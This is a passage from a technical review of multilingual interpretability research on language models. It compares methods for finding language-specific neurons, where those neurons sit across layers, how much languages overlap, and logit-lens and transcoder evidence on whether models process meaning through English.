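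LAPE's activity threshold does not explain why it selects so few neurons in the early layers. Neurons in layers 0 to 2 fire 34 to 38% of the time on average, compared with 31% in layer 28, yet LAPE selects 56 neurons from those three layers combined and 691 from layer 28. Distribution-aware selection has no activity threshold, and the neurons it selects are spread across the layers in nearly the same way.

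The choice of criterion matters more outside this group of methods. Kojima and colleagues ranked units by how well they classify text. They found both the top 1,000 and the bottom 1,000 mainly in the first and last few layers, and units from the middle of the ranking mainly in the middle layers. They report this pattern for XGLM, BLOOM and Llama 2, in all sizes and languages tested. For BLOOM this contradicts the LAPE counts, although the largest BLOOM model they tested had 3 billion parameters and the one in the table has 7 billion.

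By the same criterion, a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, also has an early group. In *NeuronMoE*, Li and Yanaka (2026) counted 342 units specific to English or Greek in layer 0 and 7 in layer 10. They used these counts to decide where to add experts, which are extra feed-forward blocks that the model can switch between, when extending the model to Greek. After training on Greek, the experts also developed language-specific neurons mainly in early and late layers. However, Li and Yanaka had placed more experts in the layers with more language-specific units, so the two patterns are not independent.

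One plausible reason for the disagreement, which none of these studies tests, is that averaging over a text picks up neurons that respond to only a few of its tokens. Suppose an early neuron responds to common German words such as "der" and "und", firing on 10% of German tokens and hardly ever on other languages. Its average activation would be reliably higher on German texts, so it would classify them almost perfectly. LAPE would reject it because 10% is far below the activity threshold. Distribution-aware selection would also reject it, because on the other 90% of German tokens the neuron behaves as it does in any other language. The distributions would therefore overlap by about 0.9, well above the 0.40 cut-off used for Llama-3.1-8B. Such neurons should be most common near the input, where the residual stream still mostly reflects the individual token.

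The early group that Kojima and colleagues found may also consist partly of attention units, which LAPE normally ignores. Attention units make up 39% of the units they ranked in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

### Training data, vocabulary and instruction tuning

LAPE places 27% of the language-specific neurons it identifies in the first five layers of Llama 2 7B, but 4% in those of Llama-3.1-8B. The method and the number of layers are the same, so some other difference between the models must explain the gap. *Language Arithmetics* suggests architecture or training data but tests neither.

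The share of English in the training data does not alone determine where language-specific neurons sit. It seemed a natural explanation when only Llama 2 and BLOOM were available, because Llama 2's training text was overwhelmingly English and only 34% of BLOOM's was. But only about 5% of Llama 3.1's training data was non-English, and its neurons still sit late, as they do in the far more multilingual Aya-Expanse. The total amount of non-English text might determine their depth, since Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly seven times as much text as Llama 2.

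Another possible explanation is the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 about 128,000 and BLOOM about 250,000. A small vocabulary breaks text in most languages into short fragments, which the early layers have to combine into words. With a larger vocabulary, more tokens are whole words of one language, so a token's starting vector may already identify the language. This would explain the difference between Llama 2 and the other two models. SmolLM3-3B fits less well, because its vocabulary is about as large as Llama 3.1's but its early share under LAPE is three times as high. Testing this properly would require training the same model with two different tokenisers, which none of these studies did.

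In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) studied versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B that had undergone instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests. They measured each neuron's average absolute activation on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, and calculated what share of the total came from each. The 2% of neurons with the highest share for Spanish were concentrated in the final layers, as were the top 2% for Chinese. Those for English and code were spread more evenly across the layers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning moves the early, language-specific processing of the input into parts of the model that all languages share.

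Instruction tuning is not necessary for the late pattern, though it could still strengthen it. BLOOM, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo all show the pattern without instruction tuning, and the instruction-tuned Aya-Expanse models show a similar one.

Li and Yanaka found an early group in the untuned Llama-3.2-3B, while Armstrong and colleagues found Spanish and Chinese neurons mostly late in the tuned version. These results don't show whether tuning caused the difference, because the two studies used different criteria, languages and kinds of units. Armstrong and colleagues also examined no untuned models and acknowledge that their comparison with Llama 2 is indirect. Running one criterion on the same model before and after tuning would settle the question with fairly little compute.

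### Where translations look alike

To try to explain the U shape, Tang and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a set of questions translated into several languages. At every layer, they computed one vector to represent each text and measured how similar the vectors of translations were.

The similarity rises quickly over the first layers, peaks, then gradually falls to a low value near the output. Language-specific neurons follow roughly the reverse curve and are few where translations are most alike. Tang and colleagues conclude that the early neurons help convert each language into a shared representation and that the late ones help convert that representation back into the words of a particular language. Kojima and colleagues interpret their own counts the same way.

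This account fits the late layers of all the models in the table, but its explanation of the early layers is harder to defend. Llama-3.1-8B also has to process input in French or Chinese, yet it has few language-specific neurons in its first layers. If it converts its input into a shared representation, it must do so largely by other means, perhaps through attention or through neurons that many languages use. The comparison is also only a correlation between two curves in one model. It covers only translations, so it does not show whether unrelated sentences also become more similar in the middle layers, which would mean that part of the rise in similarity has nothing to do with meaning.

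### Attention and encoder models

Zhao and colleagues used parallel detection to find language-specific units in attention as well, and *Language Arithmetics* cites their work among the studies that found specialisation in both early and late layers. It is less clear how the attention units alone are distributed. Kojima and colleagues and Li and Yanaka pool them with feed-forward units, so their totals do not show which type produces the early peak.

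A U-like distribution can appear even in a model trained on only one language. In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) studied ParsBERT, a 12-layer encoder trained only on Persian. They gave it 1,000 sentences in each of eight other languages and applied LAPE to the 768 entries of each layer's output vector, so their "neurons" are not feed-forward neurons. The language-specific entries were concentrated in layer 2 and the top layers.

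Most of these entries were specific to Japanese, and none were specific to English, French, German or Turkish. ParsBERT cannot have learned Japanese from its training data. Basirat and colleagues suggest that the Persian tokeniser has few word pieces in common with Japanese text, which makes the activations for Japanese easy to separate from those for other languages. An entry can therefore be classed as "language-specific" just because the input is unlike the model's training data.

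Basirat and colleagues also used LAPE to look for entries specific to grammatical cases and genders. These too were most common in layer 2 and the final layer, so the two-ended pattern in ParsBERT is not unique to language identity. It may reflect how selective the activations are at each depth, whatever property is tested. Repeating the case and gender tests on Llama 2's feed-forward neurons could show whether the same holds there.

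### What a count by layer leaves out

A count gives every selected neuron the same weight, however little it adds to the residual stream. It also does not account for depth. A neuron in layer 2 can influence the output through everything the later layers compute, while one in the last layer can influence it only directly. Tang and colleagues switched off all of a language's neurons together, so their results do not separate the contribution of the 7,000 in the second layer from that of the neurons in late layers. Comparing depths would require switching off equal numbers of neurons in different layers and measuring the damage each time.

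Counts are also relative, because LAPE selects the top 1% of neurons in each model. If a newer model has many more strongly selective neurons in its late layers, weaker ones in the early layers drop out of the top 1%, even if they are as selective as their counterparts in Llama 2. The fall in the early share from 27% to 4% could mean that Llama-3.1-8B does less language-specific processing near the input, or only that it has more highly selective neurons near the output.

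## How many does each language have, and which languages share them?

LAPE finds far fewer language-specific neurons for English than for other languages. The counts for the other languages differ several-fold, and closely related languages often share most of their language-specific neurons. The counts and the overlap both depend heavily on the criterion used to identify these neurons and on which languages are compared.

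### Why English has so few

Tang and colleagues counted 836 neurons specific to English in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and between 4,980 and 6,154 for each of six other languages. They suggest that English needs fewer specific neurons because it is the model's dominant language.

If English has few neurons because it dominates the training data, it should have more in models trained on more balanced data, but by LAPE's count it doesn't. *Language Arithmetics* found 55 English neurons in the 8-billion-parameter Aya-Expanse, against 181 to 1,636 for each of 20 other languages. Another dominant language should also have few, but in Qwen3-4B, a small model that focuses heavily on Chinese, LAPE finds 530 Chinese neurons and only 90 English ones. Neither case is decisive, since English may still be the largest language in both models' training data.

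The rival explanation is that LAPE misses most of the English neurons, because it can't detect neurons that are less active on English than on other languages. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, which does detect them, finds 188 single-language neurons for English in Llama-3.1-8B where LAPE finds 61. Mean-patching LAPE's 61 neurons raises the loss on English Wikipedia text by 0.004, while patching the 188 raises it by 1.47. But 188 is still far fewer than the 780 for French and 915 for Indonesian, so the neurons LAPE misses explain only part of the gap between English and other languages.

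The two explanations may be compatible. Setting the 188 neurons to zero raises the English loss by only 0.011, because their activations on English are already close to zero. The model gets worse at English when they are set to levels typical of other languages, so many of them may signal that a text is *not* in English. A model that treats English as its default might need fewer neurons to mark English than to mark other languages. That would fit Tang and colleagues' account, though these experiments don't test whether the model treats English as a default.

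Zhao and colleagues conclude the opposite, that English has the most language-specific neurons in Mistral 7B and in Vicuna, a chat model built on Llama 2. They infer this from overlaps between languages and don't give counts. Suppose English had 10,000 neurons and French 2,000, with 1,000 in common. The shared neurons would be half of the French set but only a tenth of the English one, so a low share can indicate a large set. It can also mean that English shares few neurons with other languages. And because parallel detection doesn't compare languages, a high English count would include any neurons that work on other languages as well as English.

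### Scripts, relatives and training data

*Language Arithmetics* provides the widest set of counts, for 21 languages. These are some of its figures for Llama-3.1-8B, using the 1% and the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy:

| Language | Script | Neurons at 1% | Neurons at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | Tibetan | 1,492 | 5,687 |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 781 | 3,199 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 681 | 2,286 |
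| Maltese | Latin | 617 | 5,043 |
| Korean | Hangul | 556 | 1,484 |
| Danish | Latin | 431 | 3,344 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 400 | 1,913 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 394 | 1,546 |
| French | Latin | 269 | 1,786 |
| English | Latin | 61 | 151 |

The paper concludes that languages in non-Latin scripts have more neurons, and suggests that complex writing systems require dedicated neurons. At the 1% level, the seven non-Latin languages average 706 neurons, against 390 for the 13 Latin-script languages other than English, though Maltese, which uses Latin script, has more than Arabic or Russian. At the 5% level the difference disappears, with averages of 2,629 for the non-Latin languages and 2,793 for the Latin-script ones.

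A strict cut-off probably favours languages with no close relative in the comparison. A neuron that fires only on Korean has an entropy of zero, while one that fires equally on Swedish, Danish and Norwegian only has an entropy of $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ and is more likely to be excluded. A looser cut-off includes more of these shared neurons, which would explain why the Danish count grows almost eightfold and the Korean count less than threefold. Maltese fits this explanation less well, because its count grows more than eightfold although its closest relative in the set is Arabic.

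Scarce training data may also raise the count. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found more neurons for Persian and Danish than for English, and take this to mean that models devote more capacity to underrepresented languages. Tibetan, which has the most neurons of any language in Llama-3.1-8B, is a problem for that view because the model answers only 32% of Tibetan reading questions correctly, compared with 85% of English ones. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. A high count may just mean that the text is unusual for the model, as Japanese was for the Persian-only ParsBERT.

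### Overlap between languages

In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons at the 1% level. *Language Arithmetics* reports this as about three quarters of each language's set, but the counts in its table give just under 70%. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250. Languages in non-Latin scripts share very few neurons with those in Latin script.

Kojima and colleagues found almost no sharing between languages. They selected 2,000 units for each of six languages, and in the smallest XGLM model any two languages shared between 21 and 93 units, or less than 5%. Two random sets of that size would share about 18, and somewhat more if they were concentrated in the first and last layers, as the selected units are.

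Much of the contrast comes from how the methods select neurons. Kojima and colleagues' ranking penalises neurons shared between languages, while LAPE can list a shared neuron under both. The choice of languages also matters, because no two of English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese are as close as Swedish and Danish.

The few overlaps don't match how closely the languages are related. French and Chinese share the most units, 93, while French and Spanish share 57. This may be because each language's set includes its least active units as well as its most active ones, so a unit among the most active for French and the least active for Chinese would count as shared.

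Switching off one language's neurons can also show whether another language depends on them. When Tang and colleagues zeroed the French neurons in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4's average grade for the model's Spanish answers fell from 3.51 to 2.29. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered it to 2.01, so zeroing the French neurons hurt the Spanish answers almost as much.

Sharing also varies between models. Tang and colleagues noticed that neurons in larger models more often belong to a single language. Zhao and colleagues found much less overlap in BLOOMZ, an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM, than in Mistral or Vicuna.

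### Chinese and Japanese

About 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons that Tang and colleagues found in Llama 2 overlapped. Distribution-aware selection separates shared neurons from the rest, and in Llama-3.1-8B it gives these counts:

| Language | Single-language neurons | Multi-language neurons | Share that are multi-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 27 | 376 | 93.3% |
| Japanese | 247 | 371 | 60.0% |
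| Vietnamese | 199 | 148 | 42.7% |
| English | 188 | 76 | 28.8% |
| Spanish | 616 | 220 | 26.3% |
| French | 780 | 198 | 20.2% |
| Indonesian | 915 | 84 | 8.4% |

The largest shared group is the 232 neurons that only Chinese and Japanese share. Mean-patching them raises the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.5 and 2.5. Patching the 27 neurons specific to Chinese raises the Chinese loss by only 0.009. A study that looked only at single-language neurons could conclude, wrongly, that Chinese hardly depends on any particular neurons. Chinese and Japanese also share a large group in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and in Aya-23-8B, an earlier relative of Aya-Expanse.

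Other shared groups matter less in Llama-3.1-8B. French and Spanish share 129 neurons, and Indonesian and Vietnamese share 26. Patching either group does little damage, presumably because these languages have many neurons of their own. In SmolLM3-3B, however, patching the small Indonesian–Vietnamese group does considerable damage. SmolLM3 officially supports neither language, and the paper suggests that the model may rely on a few neurons for both.

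Both papers attribute the Chinese–Japanese overlap to shared characters, and the counts give this some support. Japanese mixes Chinese characters with two syllabic scripts of its own, while Chinese uses only characters. Neurons tied to characters would respond to both languages, and those tied to the syllabic scripts only to Japanese. Japanese should then have many neurons of its own and Chinese very few, as in the table.

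Shared grammar is a less likely cause. Chinese puts the verb before its object and hardly inflects its words, while Japanese puts the verb last and adds strings of endings to it. Chinese is closer to Vietnamese than to Japanese in both respects. But a Chinese–Vietnamese group is not among the four most frequent, so it can contain at most 26 neurons. Shared subject matter doesn't explain the overlap either. Patching the Chinese–Japanese group does nearly as much damage on FLORES as on Wikipedia, and FLORES contains the same sentences translated into many languages.

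An example from Tang and colleagues also suggests that script matters. They zeroed the neurons for Simplified Chinese in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and asked it, in Simplified Chinese, to describe reaching the summit of Everest. The model answered in well-formed Chinese sentences, but it used Traditional characters, mixed in English, and replaced two of the characters in the mountain's name with Latin letters. This is only one answer, though, and it concerns the difference between two forms of Chinese writing more than what Chinese shares with Japanese.

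Characters can't fully explain the overlap, because another 78 neurons are shared by Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese, and Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet. Chinese and Japanese are the only two of the seven languages that don't use it, so a neuron that responds to any non-Latin text would look like a Chinese–Japanese neuron. Adding Korean or Russian would help identify such neurons. A more direct test would be to check whether the shared neurons still respond to Japanese written only in syllabic script, or to Chinese in Latin transcription.

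Two languages may also share neurons because both are prominent in the training data. In Qwen3-4B, English most often shares neurons with Chinese alone, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B it most often shares them with French and Spanish together. The paper attributes this to Chinese being a major language in Qwen3-4B, on a level with English.

### Language, culture and task

A neuron that responds to Danish text may be responding to something that tends to come with the language, such as Danish customs or institutions. Namazifard and Galke tried to separate culture neurons from language neurons. They assembled 85.2 million tokens of text on six cultures, including proverbs, social norms, survey statements about values, and poetry. They applied LAPE's formula with cultures in place of languages, and removed every neuron that LAPE also selected for the matching language when run on Wikipedia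 text.

On average, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing only these raised perplexity on cultural texts by about 76% as much as zeroing all the culture neurons did. Namazifard and Galke conclude that models store much of their cultural knowledge separately from language.

The design doesn't fully support this, because it pairs each culture with one language. A neuron that responds to informal or poetic Danish, but not to the Danish of an encyclopedia, would be classified as a Danish culture neuron. Texts about Danish culture in English, or about other cultures in Danish, would better separate culture from language.

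The evidence is stronger for language neurons because FLORES keeps the content the same across languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, mean-patching a language's single-language neurons raised the model's loss in that language by 1.20 on Wikipedia text and 1.69 on FLORES, averaged over the seven languages. If the neurons responded mainly to topics associated with a language, the effect should have been smaller on FLORES.

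A neuron's role can also change from one input to the next. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave models the same question in ten languages and recorded which neurons were active (above zero) at the question's last token. They called a neuron specific if it was active in one language, partially shared if in several, and all-shared if in all ten. In BLOOMZ, almost no neuron kept the same label across all the examples of a task. German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers.

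These labels are much less stable than LAPE's because each one depends on a single token per language. A neuron that fires at random on 20% of tokens, whatever the language, would count as specific about 27% of the time, since the probability that it is active in exactly one of ten languages is $10 \times 0.2 \times 0.8^9 \approx 0.27$. A neuron that fires on 60% of French tokens and 2% of tokens in each other language would count as specific to French on only about half the examples. A neuron's label can therefore change between examples even if the neuron has a stable preference for French over millions of tokens. This much noise could also hide similarities between related languages.

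The differences between tasks are harder to attribute to chance. More of BLOOMZ's neurons were specific or partially shared when it named capital cities, while many more were active in all ten languages when it judged whether one sentence follows from another. Wang and colleagues also found more neurons active in all ten languages in BLOOMZ than in the original BLOOM, so instruction tuning seems to increase their proportion.

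## What happens between the input language and the output language?

Many researchers describe the path from input to output in three stages. The early layers turn text in any language into a representation that languages largely share, the middle layers use it to determine what to write, and the late layers convert the result into words of the output language. Good evidence supports the shared representation in the middle layers and the conversion in the late layers. It is less clear whether the shared representation is in any sense English, and whether language-specific neurons perform the conversion near the input.

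### Reading a middle layer with the logit lens

The idea that models work in English owes much to a method called the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens compares the residual stream with the model's output vectors at an earlier layer instead of after the last one. It takes the state $x_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, rescales it as the model would after the last layer, and gives each token $w$ the probability

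$$p_\ell(w) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot x_\ell)}{\sum_u \exp(e_u \cdot x_\ell)}$$

This is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all the remaining layers.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2. One of their prompts lists four French words with their Chinese translations, such as "neige" and 雪 (snow). It then gives "fleur" (flower) and stops where the Chinese translation should begin. After its last layer, the 7-billion-parameter model ranks the correct translation, 花, first. But in the middle layers the top token is "flower", although the prompt contains no English.

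To measure this over many prompts, they chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. They could then read the probability of each version directly at every layer. In the 70-billion-parameter model, translation into Chinese goes through three phases:

| Layers | Entropy of the prediction | Language with the most probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | About 14 bits | None |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
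| 71–80 | Low | Chinese |

The logit lens reveals almost nothing in the first half of Llama 2, where the entropy of its output is close to the roughly 15 bits that would result from spreading the probability evenly over the model's 32,000 tokens. The lens detects only the part of the state that lines up with the output vectors. Wendler and colleagues found this alignment to be weak, at about 20% of the output vectors' alignment with one another, until it rose to 30% in the last ten layers. The logit lens therefore misses most of what the middle layers represent.

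English also came first when the target language was French, German or Russian, and when the task was to fill in a missing word. The exception was a task in which the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, where Chinese rose alongside English. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the detour through English is smaller when a language has its own tokens for whole words.

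### English, or a shared space close to English?

This result could mean that the model translates the input into English, solves the task in English and translates the answer back. It could also mean that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, and that the output vector for "flower" is closer to that concept than the vector for 花 is. Wendler and colleagues favour the second explanation.

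The difference matters because English lacks some distinctions that other languages have. French uses "fleuve" for a river that reaches the sea and "rivière" for one that joins another river. A model that passed through the English word "river" would lose this distinction, while a shared space could preserve it.

The logit lens alone can't settle the question, partly because it turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. If a state scores 10 for "flower" and 8 for 花, "flower" gets about 7.4 times the probability of 花. The English word can therefore get most of the probability even when the state matches both words well.

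Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue for the first reading, at least for words that carry most of the meaning. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, which they list as trained only on English, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B, and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which supports 23 languages.

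Most of the words that appeared in English first were nouns and verbs. In Llama and Aya, articles and prepositions rarely did. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the lens showed "water" and "lake" before the model wrote "eau" and "lac", but no English version of "du" or "le". So the model does not seem to compose a whole English sentence and then translate it.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals. They computed a vector for each topic from sentences in one language and added it to the residual stream while the model wrote in that language or another. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than those from any other language, including the one the model was writing in. They argue that in a truly universal representation space, vectors from all languages should work equally well.

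This argument assumes that sentences in every language give equally good estimates of a topic's direction. A model trained mostly on English may represent English sentences more precisely, so averaging over them could give a more accurate estimate even if all the languages share one space. The vectors for the same topic were fairly similar across languages.

Another of their experiments fits a shared space better. Suppose the state for a question about Canada's capital is a sum of two parts, one for Ottawa and one for the language of the question. Mixing the Dutch and English states in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ should then leave the answer intact and change only the language part:

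$$\alpha\,(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}) + (1-\alpha)(h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

When Schut and colleagues mixed states in this way, the output language changed but the models answered about as accurately as before. The models answered most often in English, which suggests a bias towards English as an output language, but not that the fact itself is stored in English.

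### Evidence from other languages and other training data

Models don't seem to work entirely in English, because many of the correct answers in their middle layers are words in other languages. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translate words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages. They used the logit lens to record the language of every correct answer that appeared before the final few layers. English accounted for 30.7% of these answers in Aya and 48.5% in Llama, and most of the others were in languages with plenty of training data. English was still by far the most common language, perhaps partly because the instructions were always in English.

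The favoured language also depends on training. Zhao and colleagues looked at Chinese Llama, a version of Llama with additional Chinese vocabulary and training. In its middle layers, the logit lens showed mostly Chinese, even for prompts in other languages.

A stronger test is to train a model without English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text. They trained another on equal amounts of only the other four languages.

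To see inside these models, they used cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder is a substitute for a model's feed-forward layers, trained to reproduce their outputs using features of which only a few are active at once. Each feature reads its input at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$z_\ell = \text{ReLU}(W_\ell x_\ell + b_\ell), \qquad \hat h_m = \sum_{\ell \le m} D_{\ell \to m}\, z_\ell + c_m$$

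Here $x_\ell$ is the input to feed-forward layer $\ell$, $z_\ell$ contains the feature activations computed from it, and $\hat h_m$ is the reconstructed output of feed-forward layer $m$. Researchers can then estimate how strongly each feature influences later ones to follow a computation through the model.

Harrasse and colleagues gave each feature a score much like LAPE. The score is high when the feature is active equally often in all languages. On average it was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower near the output. The model without English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so shared features in the middle layers do not require English or any other dominant language. But English did have more influence as its share of the training text grew, with the overlap between its features and those of other languages rising from 77% to 84%.

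These models had only about 178 million parameters, but Harrasse and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-1B. They did not find it in their 4-layer models, which suggests that a model needs a certain depth to develop a shared middle.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the same method on a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were among the most influential for all three, so the computations overlapped only partly.

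Replacing the features for "antonym" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" also worked in all three languages. The synonym replacement needed unnaturally strong activations, up to six times those on the English synonym prompt. But it worked at about the same strength in each language, as one would expect if all three use the same mechanism.

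English still had an advantage, because the shared features for "large" often raised the probability of the English word directly, while other languages depended more on additional features for producing their own words. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. This also accounts for most of the logit-lens results, because the lens measures how strongly a state favours each possible output. The case studies are selected successes, and the method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

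### How much do languages share in the middle?

Tang and colleagues had shown that translations become more alike in the middle layers of Llama 2, but not whether unrelated sentences do too. Two later studies made that comparison. Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and compared them with those active in its translation and in unrelated paragraphs. Translations shared more features in the middle layers than near the input or output, and more than unrelated paragraphs did. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* made a similar comparison between pairs of sentences in three 32-layer models, including Llama-3-8B. In certain layers, the states of translations became more similar relative to those of unrelated sentences. Both results show that part of the similarity reflects meaning.

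The languages do not merge completely. In the paper's plot of the states of parallel questions along their two main directions of variation, Dutch and Italian were close to English at every depth. Japanese and Korean moved towards English in the middle layers but remained somewhat apart.

Models can share grammar across languages, as well as meaning. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, studied how models match a verb to its subject in 29 languages. Their prompts give a verb, ask for its present tense and end just before the model has to complete the form. They prepared pairs of prompts with different pronouns, such as "I" and "she", then ran the model on one prompt while replacing the output of a single attention head (one of the separate units in an attention layer) with that head's output on the other prompt.

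Let $\Delta$ be the score of the verb ending that fits the second prompt minus the score of the ending that fits the first. The effect of replacing a head is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{replaced}} - \Delta_{\text{first}}}{\Delta_{\text{second}} - \Delta_{\text{first}}}$$

A value of 1 means that this head alone could completely change the model's preference. Repeating this for every head gives a map of which heads matter in each language. The maps were clearly similar across languages whose verbs change with the subject, including ones that are not closely related. Languages without such changes had less similar maps, according to a related measure that also works for them. English was in between, and was closer to the conjugating languages in the third person singular, where its verbs take an ending.

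Translation into English probably doesn't explain this sharing. English uses "speak" for "I", "you", "we" and "they", so the model could not choose the right Spanish ending from the English verb alone. The result also suggests that Schut and colleagues' lens did not detect some of what languages share, since a grammatical feature can be common to many languages without making any particular English word likely. But Gidi and colleagues used prompts that resemble entries in a grammar table and kept only cases that the model answered correctly, so ordinary sentences may involve other heads.

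### Switching off one stage at a time

Zhao and colleagues proposed a version of the three-stage account in which the middle layers reason in English. They tested it by switching off the units that parallel detection had found for a language, one stage at a time. They report switching off the same number of units in each setting. The table shows the changes in accuracy on XQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. The figures for other languages are averages over German, Chinese and Spanish.

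| Model and layers affected | Change in English | Change in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, first 8 | −1.0 points | −7.9 points |
| Vicuna, middle 22 | −16.6 points | −15.3 points |
| Vicuna, last 2 | +0.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Mistral, first 6 | −0.9 points | −7.4 points |
| Mistral, middle 23 | −3.9 points | −8.7 points |
| Mistral, last 3 | −0.7 points | −1.0 points |

The changes the paper gives for English in Vicuna (−0.5, −15.9 and −0.4) do not match its own accuracy scores, which the table uses.

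Removing the early units hurts performance considerably in the target language and little in English, as expected of language-specific units. But the result depends heavily on the boundary between stages, which Zhao and colleagues chose by looking for the largest loss in Chinese and the smallest in English on this same test. Vicuna lost only 0.4 points in Chinese with the boundary after layer 6, but 10.6 with it after layer 8. It also lost 9.6 points in German and 3.2 in Spanish, two languages that played no part in choosing the boundary, so the effect isn't just a product of that choice.

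Evidence from Vicuna weakens the claim that the middle units are language-specific. Switching off the model's middle units for Spanish lowered scores by 27.1 points in Spanish and 28.0 in English. Zhao and colleagues take the damage to English as evidence that the model relies on English in these layers. But switching off units that are necessary for all languages would produce the same result, and parallel detection does not exclude such units. Switching off random units in the same model did almost no damage, so the selected units are important, but they don't seem to be important to one language in particular.

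A second test, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, indicates which units are responsible. Switching off only the middle attention units lowered Vicuna's score by 24.1 points in English and 9.2 in other languages. Switching off only the middle feed-forward units lowered it by 0.3 and 2.0 points. The contrast was the same in Mistral, although its attention units mattered about equally to English and to the other languages. These results suggest that the middle attention units contribute a lot and are largely shared across languages, while the middle feed-forward neurons may be language-specific but contribute little.

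The evidence for the last stage is weaker than the many language-specific neurons near the output would suggest. When the models summarised articles, switching off these neurons in the last two or three layers lowered the average score in languages other than English by only 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral, from about 26. English scores hardly changed. Other late layers, or neurons that the method missed, may be able to serve the same function.

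### Neurons that move the state

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* looks for the neurons that move the residual stream into the shared space and out of it again. For each layer, it computes the average state on sentences in a language such as Japanese. It also computes a centre for the shared space, by averaging the states of English sentences and their Japanese translations. The score of neuron $j$ measures how much closer its own contribution $a_j v_j$ brings the state to a chosen centre $C$:

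$$\text{score}_j = \text{average over sentences of } \big[\cos(x_{\text{mid}} + a_j v_j,\, C) - \cos(x_{\text{mid}},\, C)\big]$$

Here $x_{\text{mid}}$ is the state just before the feed-forward layer adds its output, and $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Type-1 neurons, which come from layers 1 to 20, move the state towards the shared centre. Type-2 neurons, which come from layers 21 to 32, move it towards the language's centre. The study selects the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of each type.

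Most type-2 neurons are in the final layer, and many respond mainly to one language. Type-1 neurons are in the first and middle layers and are mostly not language-specific. In Llama-3-8B, the Dutch and Italian type-1 sets share 75% of their combined neurons, compared with 51% for the type-2 sets. This supports the idea that newer Llama models, which have few language-specific neurons near the input, bring languages into the shared space partly with neurons that several languages use.

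Setting the 1,000 type-1 neurons to zero made translations much harder to distinguish from unrelated sentences by the similarity of their states. It also harmed question answering. On questions that Llama-3-8B had originally answered fairly well, the average score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1, fell as follows:

| Language | Original score | Change without type-1 neurons | Change without random neurons |
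|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |

The neurons clearly matter, but the differences between languages don't fit the proposed explanation well. Japanese and Korean start furthest from English, so they should depend most on neurons that move them closer. Instead, removing the neurons harms Dutch and Italian most, although the paper argues that these languages are already close to the shared space. Removing the neurons may also disrupt functions other than the move between spaces.

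The scoring method also assumes that English is central to the shared space, since half of every shared centre comes from English. It can therefore show how states move towards a region between English and another language, but it can't provide independent evidence that models work in English.

### Where the model sets the output language

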